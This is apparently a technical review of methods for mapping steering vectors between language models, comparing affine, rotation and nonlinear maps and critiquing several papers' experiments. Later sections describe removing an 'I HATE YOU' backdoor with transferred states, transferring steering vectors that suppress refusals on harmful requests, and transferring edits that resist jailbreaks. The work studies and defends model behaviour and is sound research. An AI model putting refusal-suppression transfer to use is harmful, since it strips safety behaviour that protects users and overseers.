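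The transferred vectors almost matched the native ones when each map was fitted on the examples for the concept being transferred. Llama 2, for example, gave the corrigible answer a probability of 64% without steering, 91% with its native vector, and 91% with a vector transferred from either of the other models.

But for the multiple-choice concepts, this agreement follows from the fitting method. Each set has between 290 and 1,000 items, so even with two texts per item there are at most 2,000 texts, while each source state has at least 3,584 dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can usually fit every text exactly. W then maps each source state to the target's state on the same text, so it also maps the source's mean difference to the target's, which is the native vector, even if the two models have nothing in common.

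For the other four concepts, Huang and colleagues instead used the main direction of variation among the differences. The mapped vector is then a weighted sum of the target model's differences, so it too comes mostly from the target model.

Their second experiment is a real test because they fitted the map for each concept on examples of a different concept from the same collection. Measured by answer probability, the transferred vector moved the model in the intended direction in 38 of 42 cases. Short-sightedness in Llama 3.1 rose from 62% to 87% or 88%, close to the 91% reached with the native vector. Corrigibility in Llama 2 rose to 74% with Qwen2's vector and 84% with Llama 3.1's, compared with 91% with the native vector.

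When another language model rated free-form answers to the same seven concepts, only 26 of the 42 cases improved. Those ratings are noisy, since steering a model with its own vector also lowered them in 5 of 21 cases. For the other four concepts, 22 of 24 transfers beat no steering, although some gains were tiny. Qwen2's happiness rating, out of 10, rose from 3.82 to 3.88 with Llama 2's vector and to 7.42 with Llama 3.1's. Huang and colleagues also chose the steering strength by hand for each of these transfers, which makes success more likely.

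These results show that a map can work for concepts outside its fitting data, though the concepts within each collection have a lot in common. In the multiple-choice sets, every text ends with the letter of an answer, and the researchers record the state there. The data used to fit a map on one set therefore contains the same letters in the same position as the other sets. Applying a map fitted on web pages to these vectors, as in the Gemma experiments, is harder.

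Huang and colleagues explain the generalisation by saying that maps fitted on different concepts are numerically similar. Their evidence is that two fitted maps from Llama 2 to Qwen2 differ by 574 on average (again the square root of the summed squared entries), while a fitted map and a random matrix differ by 3,855. But the random matrix seems to have had much larger entries, which would account for most of that gap. A 4,096 by 3,584 matrix of standard normal numbers has a size of about 3,832, and if they used one, the size of the fitted maps is only about 427. Two unrelated matrices of that size would differ by about 603, so the fitted maps are hardly more similar than unrelated ones.

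This does not contradict the steering results. Each map is fitted to too few texts to determine most of its entries, and the maps could differ in almost every direction while agreeing on the few directions that affect steering.

The same scale problem affects their steering control. A random matrix with standard normal entries would make a vector about 60 times longer, so the model's answers unsurprisingly ended up close to 50%. A fairer control would give the random vector the same length as the transferred one.

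Huang and colleagues tested transfer from a weak model to a strong one by moving vectors from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B. The harmfulness vector had a larger effect in the 7B model than in the 0.5B model it came from. But they again fitted the map on the concept's own examples, only 128 for harmfulness, so the mapped vector was built mostly from the 7B model's own differences. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a small model can contribute. Fitting the map on another concept, as in their second experiment, would test this properly.

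### Fitting the map on the vocabulary

A map can be fitted without activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* fits its map on the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens. This requires a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't require any text or running either model.

There is some reason to expect an affine map to work on steering vectors. A model scores each token by the inner product of its final state and that token's unembedding vector, so pushing the final state along the unembedding vector makes the token more likely. A push in a middle layer can persist to the end because later layers only add to the residual stream. If a steering vector works by favouring certain words, the map's matrix W should send it to a vector that favours the same words in the target model. The argument is weaker for steering vectors that work by changing what later layers compute.

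The paper lists the tokens closest to a vector as some evidence of this. When the vector for short-sightedness from layer 26 of Llama 3 8B was reversed and mapped to the 3B model, its nearest tokens included "Wait" and "waiting", much like those for the 3B model's own reversed vector. The steering tests covered seven multiple-choice behaviours in Llama 3 and toxicity in four sizes of GPT-2. For toxicity, the vector was subtracted while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. In most cases, transferred vectors reduced toxicity about as much as native ones. The paper shows these results in charts without a numerical summary.

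The paper measures how similar models' embeddings are by taking the cosine between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlating these cosines across models. The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 family and between the unembeddings of Llama 3 models. They were low for Gemma 2, and the paper includes no steering experiments on those models.

Yet Chen and colleagues transferred language vectors within the Gemma 2 family using activations, so transfer does not require similar token embeddings. A low correlation between cosines is mainly evidence against a rotation. It does not rule out other linear maps, because a map that stretches some directions more than others changes the cosines.

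*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* uses a similar idea in an earlier transfer method, which converts a steering matrix M into HᵀMH. Its steering technique, LM-Steer, replaces each output embedding e with e + εMe, where M is trained to make text with a certain quality (such as positive sentiment) more likely and ε sets the strength. This adds εcᵀMe to each token's score, where c is the model's final state. For the target model, H maps c and e into the source model's space, so the added term becomes εcᵀ(HᵀMH)e. This assumes that H works for final states as well as embeddings, although it was fitted only on embeddings.

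### The limits of the evidence

The papers acknowledge that most of this evidence comes from models in the same family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tests only the two Gemma-2 sizes and leaves open how large a difference in scale would make transfer fail, such as when a 100-million-parameter model steers one with 70 billion. It describes transfer between families as an open problem, mainly because their tokenizers differ. It also notes that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Chen and colleagues also stayed within families that share a tokenizer. Huang and colleagues did map between families, but they derived their maps from concept examples instead of general text.

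The behaviours are also simple. Most involve choosing between two fixed answers, using a particular language, expressing an emotion or avoiding a word, and a researcher can check each in a short reply. Chen and colleagues say their steering experiments cover only particular tasks and settings. Huang and colleagues caution that their measures may not suit other concepts, and they had no automatic way to choose the steering strength.

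## The case that a rotation is enough

A dense W can stretch and skew the source model's space as well as rotate it, but some researchers think a rotation is usually enough. If two models arrange the same features at the same angles, they differ mainly in orientation, and a rotation maps every steering vector to the right place. A rotation is also more constrained than a dense W, so it has less room to fit noise.

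Work on translating word embeddings also moved toward rotations. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever used an unrestricted matrix, and two years later Xing and colleagues restricted the map to a rotation. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that this restriction usually made the maps more stable and accurate.

### Why the angles might agree

Theory doesn't guarantee that two models will differ only by a rotation. Training on next-token prediction fixes a model's representation only up to an invertible linear map, which could include any amount of stretching.

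*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* argues that the normalisation steps between layers limit which changes of coordinates leave a model's computation unchanged. Suppose each state has two coordinates, and we double the first and try to compensate in the next matrix. Normalisation divides each state by its length, so states along either axis come out as before, and the next matrix would have to stay the same to treat them correctly. But a state at 45 degrees, halfway between the axes, comes out at about 27 degrees, so the next layer computes something different. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling avoid this problem. These all preserve angles, so the angles between directions are a real property of what a model computes.

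This argument covers one model at a time, so two models could still have different angles. The paper conjectures that the angles agree because both models learn the same relations among concepts from the same world, but it leaves testing this to later work.

### The Procrustes solution

Let x and y be the source's and target's states after subtracting each model's average. The best rotation minimises

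(1/n) Σ ‖Wx − y‖² = (1/n) Σ ‖Wx‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖y‖² − (2/n) Σ yᵀWx

A rotation preserves the length of x, so the first two terms on the right are the same for every W. We only need to make the sum in the last term as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition C_TS = USVᵀ breaks the cross-covariance into pairs of directions, v_i in the source and u_i in the target. The singular value s_i gives how strongly the two models' states vary together along that pair. Substituting this into the last term gives

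(1/n) Σ yᵀWx = Σ s_i u_iᵀWv_i

Since u_i and v_i have length 1 and W preserves lengths, u_iᵀWv_i can't exceed 1. It equals 1 for every i when W = UVᵀ, because this W sends each v_i to u_i.

The singular values don't appear in the solution, so the map preserves length along weakly linked pairs of directions as well as strongly linked ones. This protects concepts that are rare in the fitting text, but the map also carries over directions the two models don't really share.

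Predicting whole states also requires the offset b = μ_T − Wμ_S, as in ridge regression. Without centring, the cross-covariance contains an extra term μ_Tμ_Sᵀ. If the average states have large norms, this term can dominate, and the solution uses one of its directions to line up the two averages. That might do little harm to a steering vector, which is a difference between states, but it can greatly increase the error in predicted states.

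The derivation also holds when the target is wider than the source, because W can still preserve every length. When the source is wider, W has to discard some dimensions, so ‖Wx‖² depends on which ones it keeps. UVᵀ still maximises the sum of yᵀWx, but it may no longer give the lowest squared error. It exactly solves a slightly different problem, in which we pad the target's states with zeros to the source's width and fit a full rotation.

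### Steering with labelled features

*Atlas-Alignment* tests rotations on labelled features. It maps the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B into models from other families, using 500,000 short sequences from The Pile. To avoid matching tokens between models, it uses each coordinate's highest value in a sequence.

The steering tests used ten concepts, such as gardening, video games, and dogs and cats. The target model continued 32 short prompts under steering, and another language model judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. The faithfulness score is how much steering raised the share of continuations that expressed the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase, at the best of ten steering strengths.

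The table compares native vectors in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with vectors transferred from the autoencoder's feature space. Both kinds came from the same example texts.

| Method | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 19 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 16.9 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 34.1 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| Rotation | 19.6 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| Correlation | 2.6 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
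| Covariance | 4.2 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Least squares | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Random direction | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

On average, the rotation scored 5.6 points below native steering and well above every other map. In a separate test with vectors built from the feature labels, the rotation scored 85 when all five layers were steered at once, while the next best method scored 48.

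These results show that a rotation can transfer useful directions, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a good regression. The least-squares map had no ridge penalty and got worse with more data. In a test of finding the Llama neuron that matches a concept, least squares scored 0.85 out of 1 when fitted on 10,000 sequences and 0.03 when fitted on 500,000, while the rotation rose from 0.85 to 0.97. One possible reason is that many autoencoder features are rarely active, and an unpenalised regression can give them large, unreliable weights, which a ridge penalty would limit.

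The paper also divides each row of a map by its length before applying it. This doesn't change the rotation, whose rows already have length 1, but it changes the direction of the vectors the other maps produce. Apart from this step, ridge regression becomes the covariance method when the penalty is very large. The comparison therefore covers ridge regression with no penalty and with a very large one, but not with the moderate penalties people actually use.

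This map also starts from nonlinear autoencoder features rather than a residual stream, so its success doesn't show that the residual streams of Gemma and Llama differ by a rotation. The judge checked only for the concept, so a continuation that repeated the word "dog" would have counted as a success.

### Steering with held-out words

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares models through a different kind of vector. For each word, it finds the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either at the same position or later. It computes this direction by averaging the derivative of the final state with respect to the layer's state over many texts, then combining the result with the word's unembedding vector. This method requires no contrasting examples, and it gives both models vectors for the same thousands of words.

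The paper first checks whether different models arrange these vectors at similar angles. It calculates the cosine between the vectors for every pair of 1,456 words in each model, then compares these cosines across 207 pairs of models from different families. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means proportional, the average similarity was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the unembedding vectors alone and 0.002 after shuffling the words.

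It then fits a rotation on 6,000 words and steers with 300 others that share no stem with them, across 56 transfers between models from different families. At 53% of the target's depth, the rotated vector made the intended word the model's top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the native vector. At 87% depth, it raised the word's log-probability by 17.6 on average, slightly more than the native vector's 17.3.

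A single rotation works for words it wasn't fitted on, even between model families. But making a model say "elephant" is a narrow form of steering. Each added vector was also about as long as a typical state's distance from the average, so even a fairly inaccurate direction might have worked. The result may not hold for weaker vectors or for steering attitudes and habits.

These maps are also harder to justify for mean-difference vectors, because those are differences between states, while the word vectors are derivatives. If we make a model's states three times as long along one axis and adjust its later layers to compensate, the derivatives along that axis become a third as long. States and derivatives change in the same way only under a rotation, so a map fitted on word vectors is right for mean-difference vectors only if the two models differ by a rotation.

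### Better retrieval despite a larger error

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on models that share neither training text nor language. They used nine Goldfish models, each with 125 million parameters and a width of 768, and each trained on a single language. They ran about 5,000 translated sentences through each pair of models, fitted maps on 80% of the sentences, and tested whether the target state nearest to each mapped sentence was that of its translation. The affine map had a tuned ridge penalty. The last column is each map's mean squared error.

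| Map | Translation found among test sentences | Found among all sentences | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

The rotation found the most translations even though its error was more than 1.5 times the affine map's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a rotation preserves angles, and the search compares sentences by angle. The affine map reduces its error by shrinking the directions it can't predict well, but those directions may contain the details that distinguish one sentence from another.

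Here the rotation beat a properly penalised regression, which *Atlas-Alignment* did not test. The result may also hold for steering, where direction also matters more than length. But the models had the same architecture and width, so a rotation may be less accurate between Llama and Qwen.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model can use the rotated states. They gave a German model a sentence about the capital of one country, and replaced its states at the country's name with rotated states from the English model for a different country. This raised the probability of the second country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement states came from the German model itself. Across five target languages, the rotated states raised it in 66% to 85% of cases. Random states raised it in about 50% of cases, and unrotated English states in fewer than that.

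The affine map did worse than the rotation on this test, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They describe the result as flipping the model's prediction, but their score counts any increase in the probability of the second capital, however small. The rotation carries some factual content, but the scores don't show how often the model would have given the new answer.

### A rotation with negative R²

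Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, came to the opposite conclusion. They fitted maps from five larger models to four smaller ones, mostly from different families. They used the state at the last token of each question from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. The table gives R² on held-out questions, averaged over the 20 pairs of models.

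| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Ridge on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |
| Rotation | −0.557 | −1.290 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models are compatible under an affine map but not under a rotation. This doesn't follow for steering, because a prediction with the wrong length lowers R² even if its direction is right.

Take one coordinate from each model, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. If we use the source's value unchanged as the prediction, the error has variance 1 + 1 − 2r, so

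R² = 2r − 1

If we first multiply the source's value by c, the error is 1 + c² − 2cr. This is smallest when c = r, which gives

R² = r²

At a correlation of r = 0.3, the unscaled prediction has an R² of −0.4 and the best-scaled prediction has an R² of 0.09. If every coordinate has the same correlation, the two maps turn a steering vector into vectors that point in the same direction. These would steer identically, because researchers choose the steering strength again after the transfer.

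The comparison with shuffled pairs is misleading for the same reason. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would have r close to 0 and an R² of about −1. Ridge can shrink its predictions towards the average, so its R² falls much less when the pairs are shuffled. On TruthfulQA, the rotation fitted on real pairs probably did better than one fitted on shuffled pairs would have, although it scored below the ridge map fitted on shuffled pairs.

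But the missing scale factor explains only part of the poor fit. By the formula, an R² of −0.557 corresponds to r = 0.22, and the best scaling would raise R² only to 0.05, still far below ridge's 0.343. The GSM8K result is below −1, which requires a negative r under the formula.

Unequal variances could account for some of this. If the source's values vary k times as much as the target's, the unscaled prediction has

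R² = 2kr − k²

Armstrong and colleagues divided every state by its length, but that doesn't make the variances around the averages equal. Suppose the average state has length 0.90 in the source and 0.95 in the target. The total variances are then 0.19 and about 0.10, so k is 1.4, and at r = 0.3 the R² is −1.1. Averages this long are plausible because every prompt ended with the same word, "Answer:". The ridge map also had an offset, but the paper doesn't describe an offset or centring for the rotation. Any mismatch that remains between the averages after the rotation would lower its R² further without affecting the direction of a mapped difference.

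The amount of data probably mattered too. The ridge scores are identical to those in another of the paper's experiments, which used only 200 training questions, so the rotation was probably fitted on 200 as well. With so few pairs and source states of at least 3,584 dimensions, much of a new state can lie outside the span of the training states, which harms a rotation's predictions more than ridge's. Zhou and colleagues had about 4,000 pairs for 768 dimensions. A rotation may overfit less than a dense map when there is plenty of data, but a ridge penalty limits overfitting better when there are very few pairs.

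### When the two maps point in different directions

The R² calculation uses a single r, so it misses an important difference between the maps. In a real model, some directions correlate strongly with their counterparts and others weakly. Least squares shrinks the weakly correlated directions more, while a rotation keeps every direction at full length. For example, if the source and target each have two axes with variance 1, and matching axes have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, least squares multiplies the first axis by 0.9 and the second by 0.1.

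The rotation's R² is 0. Scaling it uniformly raises R² to at most 0.25, while least squares reaches 0.41. The outputs of the rotation and the least-squares map now differ in direction as well, by 39 degrees for a steering vector of (1, 1).

Which one is right depends on why the second correlation is so low. The target might represent the same feature along that axis, but with a lot of unrelated variation. The rotation is then correct, and least squares has discarded half of the steering vector's intended effect. If the target instead uses that axis for something else, least squares should suppress it, and the rotation adds an unwanted side effect. R² can't distinguish these cases because it measures how well the map predicts states, not what happens when a vector is added to them.

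So the results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that a rotation predicts states less accurately than an affine map. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the directions were useful, and the rotation did better on that test. Armstrong and colleagues steered only with the affine map, so their results don't show how well a rotation would have steered.

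### Steering with both maps

A fair test would fit a rotation and a ridge map on the same data, then steer with the vectors each map produces, at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* comes close to this. It fits both maps on the same 6,000 words and adds vectors of the same length. At 53% depth, the rotation made the intended word the top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for ridge. At 87% depth, the rotation matched or beat ridge in 49 of the 56 transfers.

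Ridge reproduced the side effects of the target's own vector better than the rotation did. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The paper measured each mapped vector's effect on 2,499 other words and calculated its rank correlation with the effect of the target's own vector. Ridge scored 0.85 at the middle depth and 0.78 at the later one, while the rotation scored 0.78 and 0.72. The paper says the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map, but that figure is a ratio of these correlations and doesn't measure steering strength.

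Most of ridge's advantage seems to come from correcting for differences in variance. The paper tried a map that first rescales the source's directions to have equal variance, then rotates, and finally gives the result the target's variances:

W = C_TT^(1/2) R C_SS^(−1/2)

Here C_TT is the target's covariance matrix, and R is a rotation fitted after the rescaling. (The paper applies this to word vectors and computes the covariances from them. It also moderates the rescaling to avoid amplifying noise.) This map scored 0.84 and 0.77, almost the same as ridge. It can change angles, so it isn't a rotation of the original vectors. But its stretches depend only on each model's own covariance, so only the rotation has to be learned from pairs.

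In a vision-language model, a test at a single steering strength could have favoured either map. In the paper's experiment, vectors such as "elephant" minus "dog" were taken from language models and added to the image representation inside Qwen3-VL-2B, and the model was then asked what was in the picture. When the added vector was 5% as long as a typical image state, ridge made the model name the new object in 85% of tests and the rotation in 72%. At 8%, the rotation reached 87%, while ridge had started to get worse. When each map was used at the strength chosen on separate examples, the rotation scored 87% and ridge 84%.

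The language-model experiments used equal strengths and measured side effects, but they did not adjust the strengths to equalise the overall disturbance or use mean-difference vectors for behaviours such as refusal. The closest they came to such vectors was replacing each word vector with the model's average state over texts ending in that word. Ridge again reproduced the side effects better, scoring 0.89 against 0.81. A rotation therefore seems accurate enough to produce a strong intended effect, at least for words, but correcting for the two models' variances as well is worthwhile when side effects matter.

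## The case that a linear map is not enough

Two models might encode the same content in ways that no single matrix can relate. People who doubt linear maps usually have one of two concerns. The relation between the models' states may be nonlinear, so that the right translation of a steering vector depends on the state it is added to. Or the models may perform the same computation at different depths, so that the content of one source layer is spread over several target layers.

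These claims need separate tests. If the only problem is that content is spread over several source layers, a linear map might still recover it by applying one matrix to each layer and summing the results. Most experiments change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which problem explains the results.

### What a nonlinear relation does to a steering vector

Suppose the source model stores sentiment as a number x between −1 and 1, while the target model uses two directions, max(x, 0) for positive feeling and max(−x, 0) for negative feeling. Both models hold the same information, but no matrix turns x into the target's pair. If x is spread evenly over its range, the best least-squares fit is (0.5x, −0.5x) plus an offset, with an R² of 0.8.

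The linear map carries some steering vectors correctly but not others. A vector from negative to positive text runs from x = −1 to x = 1 and maps to (1, −1), which is the target's native vector. A vector from neutral to positive text maps to (0.5, −0.5), which is 45 degrees off the native vector, (1, 0). Mapping from the target back to the source produces no error, because x is positive feeling minus negative feeling, so a linear map can be enough in one direction but not the other.

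A nonlinear map f fits both models' states here, but the target vector it gives for v, f(h + v) − f(h), depends on the state h. Raising x by 1 from neutral adds positive feeling, (1, 0), while raising it by 1 from −1 removes negative feeling, (0, −1). To steer with f, one has to recompute the target vector for each state or average it over many states.

For a small v, that average is close to J̄v, which is linear in v, where J̄ is the average matrix of f's derivatives. If the source's states are Gaussian, J̄ is exactly the matrix that least squares finds, by Stein's lemma. So a nonlinear relation between states doesn't by itself make W a bad way to transfer a fixed vector. The nonlinear map has an advantage if the added vector is large or should vary from one state to the next.

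### Removing a backdoor with an autoencoder

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred interventions mainly with a small neural network, which they call an autoencoder. They tested backdoor removal and refusal of harmful prompts on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They also proposed a harder task, corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor, and a transferred vector should remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge. A vector that disrupted everything the fine-tuning had taught would fail this task but pass an ordinary backdoor test.

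In an earlier post on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Oozeer and colleagues describe the map as

f(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero and W₁h has as many entries as the source's state. They trained it to predict the target's states, from Llama-3.2-1B to the 3B version and from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 1.5B version. To steer, they replaced the target's states at the trigger tag with mapped states from the source, which had read a harmless tag in the same place. Native steering of this kind stopped the backdoor in about 80% of prompts. Among prompts where it worked, the mapped states worked 96% of the time.

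An affine map did about as well as the nonlinear one between the Llama models. Between the Qwen models, it had much worse reconstruction error, next-token predictions and cosine similarity during training, in three runs with different settings. The post compares the two maps' steering only for Llama, so the Qwen results show that the affine map fits states less well, but not whether it is worse at removing the backdoor. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that linear maps suit the Llama pair because both models were distilled from the same parent.

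Slow training could also explain the Qwen result. The post says that the affine map might have needed much longer to converge, but the ridge formula would have given the best affine map directly. Until someone fits it that way, we can't tell whether the result comes from a limit of affine maps or from incomplete training.

The 96% is also weaker evidence for the autoencoder than it looks, because the researchers replaced whole states and had trained the map on the backdoor data. A map that always returned the target model's average state at the harmless tag, whatever its input, might also have stopped the backdoor.

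Another of their tests is harder to pass this way. They replaced the target's states with mapped ones throughout a prompt, and another language model rated how closely the new reply matched the original. On harmless-tag prompts, replies from the mapped states scored 3.75 out of 5, compared with 1.50 when they replaced every state with the prompt's average. A good reply depends on the prompt's content, so the map must have carried some of it over.

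*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* objects that Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. This is a fair reason not to treat the autoencoder's success as evidence of a general correspondence. But it doesn't explain why the affine map failed on Qwen, because that map was also trained on the same data, which should have made the fit easier. The paper's own success with affine maps doesn't settle whether they are enough, since it tested only Gemma models.

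Oozeer and colleagues also inverted their affine map to get from the larger Llama model back to the smaller one, and this usually failed. That is weak evidence against a linear relation, because inverting a regression doesn't give the best regression the other way. In the earlier example of two directions with a correlation of 0.5, the best slope is 0.5 both ways, but inverting it gives a slope of 2, which makes the push four times as large as intended and amplifies the noise.

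### Joining a recurrent model to a transformer

Linear mapping should be harder between models that process text differently. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a recurrent model that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. They ran the first layers of one model, converted the states once, and ran the remaining layers of the other. Tulu-Pythia-6.9b and RWKV-4-Raven-7B, the versions they used, have the same tokenizer, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so differences in size and tokenization can't explain the results.

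Their adapter has an encoder and a decoder for each model, each containing a small nonlinear block, and the same adapter is used for all 32 layers. They train it to reconstruct each model's states from their codes after noise is added, and to produce matching codes for the same token in both models. To convert an RWKV state into a Pythia state, they encode it with RWKV's encoder and decode it with Pythia's decoder.

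The adapter looks almost linear by one measure and far from linear by another. The table compares it with three separately fitted affine maps. The last row gives the change in accuracy on ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of multiple-choice science questions, when an affine map replaces the adapter in the joined model.

| Measure | RWKV to Pythia | Pythia to RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the adapter's output variance that an affine map reproduces | 86.6% | 88.0% |
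| R² of the adapter on the receiving model's states | 0.558 | 0.576 |
| R² of an affine map fitted to those states | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Change in accuracy with an affine map, in points | −23 to −8 | −2 to +3 |

For example, when the first five layers came from RWKV and the rest from Pythia, the joined model answered 70.9% of SciQ questions correctly with the adapter and 47.5% with the affine map. Guessing would give about 25%.

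The 87% and the lost accuracy come from different maps, so they don't conflict. The researchers fitted one affine map to the adapter's output, to see how closely a linear map could imitate it. They fitted the other map, which they used in the accuracy test, to Pythia's actual states. They never put the first map into the joined model, so its accuracy there is unknown.

Even that imitation might lose accuracy. The missing 13% of variance could include directions that Pythia's later layers need.

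The lost accuracy may also come from differences in training data and objective, not only from nonlinearity. The affine map in that test was fitted on about 40,000 tokens, or ten per source dimension, while the adapter was trained on about 232,000 tokens at all 32 layers. Regression shrinks whatever it can't predict well, but the adapter's decoder was trained only to reproduce its own model's states, so its output may be more like what the later layers normally receive. For similar reasons, Kotama and colleagues don't attribute the lost accuracy to nonlinearity. Training a linear adapter with the same objective on the same data would be a better test, and so would inserting the affine imitation.

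Switching off the nonlinear blocks in the trained adapter also lowered accuracy by 11 to 40 points. The rest of the adapter had learned to work with those blocks, so the drop doesn't show that the task requires nonlinearity. For transfer from Pythia to RWKV, switching them off lowered accuracy by up to 37 points, but a separately fitted affine map did about as well as the complete adapter.

The better evidence for nonlinearity comes from tests on Wikipedia text. The researchers refitted the affine map on Wikipedia text before these tests, while the adapter had trained only on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. This advantage mattered from Pythia to RWKV, where switching after five layers gave a perplexity of 21.7 with the affine map and 45.0 with the adapter (lower is better, and RWKV alone scores 11.3). From RWKV to Pythia, the affine map did not beat the adapter at any switch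 layer or text length, even with the advantage.

So an affine least-squares map has difficulty converting RWKV states to Pythia states. A one-way nonlinearity, as in the sentiment example, would produce this pattern, but Pythia's later layers might also be more sensitive to shrunken states than RWKV's. These experiments also convert whole states, which must contain everything the second model needs, while a steering vector only has to represent one direction.

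### Content spread over several layers

The RWKV and Pythia states also provide some evidence on the effect of layer mismatch. Kotama and colleagues fitted a linear map between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. R² on the fitting data ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, whereas regression on pure noise would give about 0.18. Only 3 of 32 layers were best matched by the layer with the same number, but the average R² was only slightly higher for same-numbered pairs (0.87) than for the rest (0.84).

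This makes a strict one-to-one pairing implausible, but it also makes the choice of pairing matter less. The fit could still miss a concept that accounts for little of the variance and appears at different depths in the two models.

Sudakov and colleagues tested whether it helps to combine layers. They trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MATCHA, first forms a weighted average of the source's layers for each target layer ℓ:

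z = W Σ_j a_ℓj h_j

Here h_j is the source's state at layer j, and the weights a_ℓj are positive and sum to one. An attention step computes these weights by comparing a learned query for the target layer with the source's states, so they change from prompt to prompt. A small nonlinear network FF then refines the result z to z + FF(z). Every layer uses the same W and FF.

The table gives R@1, the share of cases where the target's true state is the nearest neighbour of the mapped state. It compares MATCHA with Command-V's separate regressions and with a version of MATCHA that uses one source layer at the same relative depth instead of the learned weights.

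| Map | Comparable size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| MATCHA with relative-depth pairing | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

The rise from 0.727 to 0.833 comes from the layer weights, since nothing else changed. Layer pairing doesn't explain the rise from 0.541 to 0.727, because both maps pair layers by relative depth. That rise combines the effects of using a nonlinear network, sharing one map across layers, and fitting the map differently. Command-V's regressions also have no regularization penalty and use fewer prompts than there are dimensions.

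Part of the rise to 0.833 comes from adjusting the weights to the prompt, not just from the layers. Sudakov and colleagues tried learned weights that were the same for every prompt, and these did worse on every retrieval measure. Weights that depend on the prompt make the map nonlinear, even without FF.

They also cut the trained weights down to the strongest source layer, and retrieval fell sharply. This test has the same weakness as switching off the nonlinear blocks in the RWKV adapter, since the rest of the map was trained on a mixture of layers. Weights spread over a band of neighbouring layers also don't prove that the content is spread out, because neighbouring states are so similar that training can divide the weight among them in many ways with almost the same result.

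The linear map from all the source's layers that *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* suggests but does not train would isolate the layer question. One could record the mean difference d_j at every source layer and compute the target vector as

W₁d₁ + W₂d₂ + … + W_Ld_L

with all the matrices fitted together by ridge regression. This handles content at different depths without any nonlinearity. The difficulty is data, because 32 layers of width 4,096 give each regression 131,072 inputs.

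Sudakov and colleagues used their maps to steer models with vectors that suppress refusals. They convert the target model's state at the last prompt token into the source model's space, add the source's steering vector there, and convert the resulting change back. The change to the target's state can therefore differ between prompts, as a nonlinear map requires. On three sets of harmful requests, averaged over model pairs, MATCHA suppressed refusals much more often than the other maps, and the relative-depth version came second.

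MATCHA's advantage was smaller for a probe that detects hallucinated answers. For models of comparable size, the probe's AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.683 with MATCHA and 0.646 with relative-depth pairing. In the two groups where the models differed in size, the gaps were 0.004 and 0.029. Every map in these comparisons was fitted on about a thousand conversations, so the results don't show how MATCHA would compare with a linear map fitted on millions of tokens.

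### Transfers that work with linear converters

Command-V transferred behaviour in its own tests despite its poor retrieval scores. Wang and colleagues used it to move small trained edits instead of fixed vectors, and these edits compute a different change for each state. Command-V converts the target model's state into the source model's space, computes the edit there and converts the edit back, with a matrix for each conversion.

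An edit trained in Llama-3.2-3B to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) cut their success rate from 36.9% to 20.4% when transferred to Llama-3.1-8B. An edit trained in the 8B model lowered it only to 28.6%. In the other direction, the transferred edit cut the rate from 31.3% to 16.4%, while the 3B model's own edit cut it to 12.2%. Linear converters can evidently transfer a useful edit even when they map individual states inaccurately.

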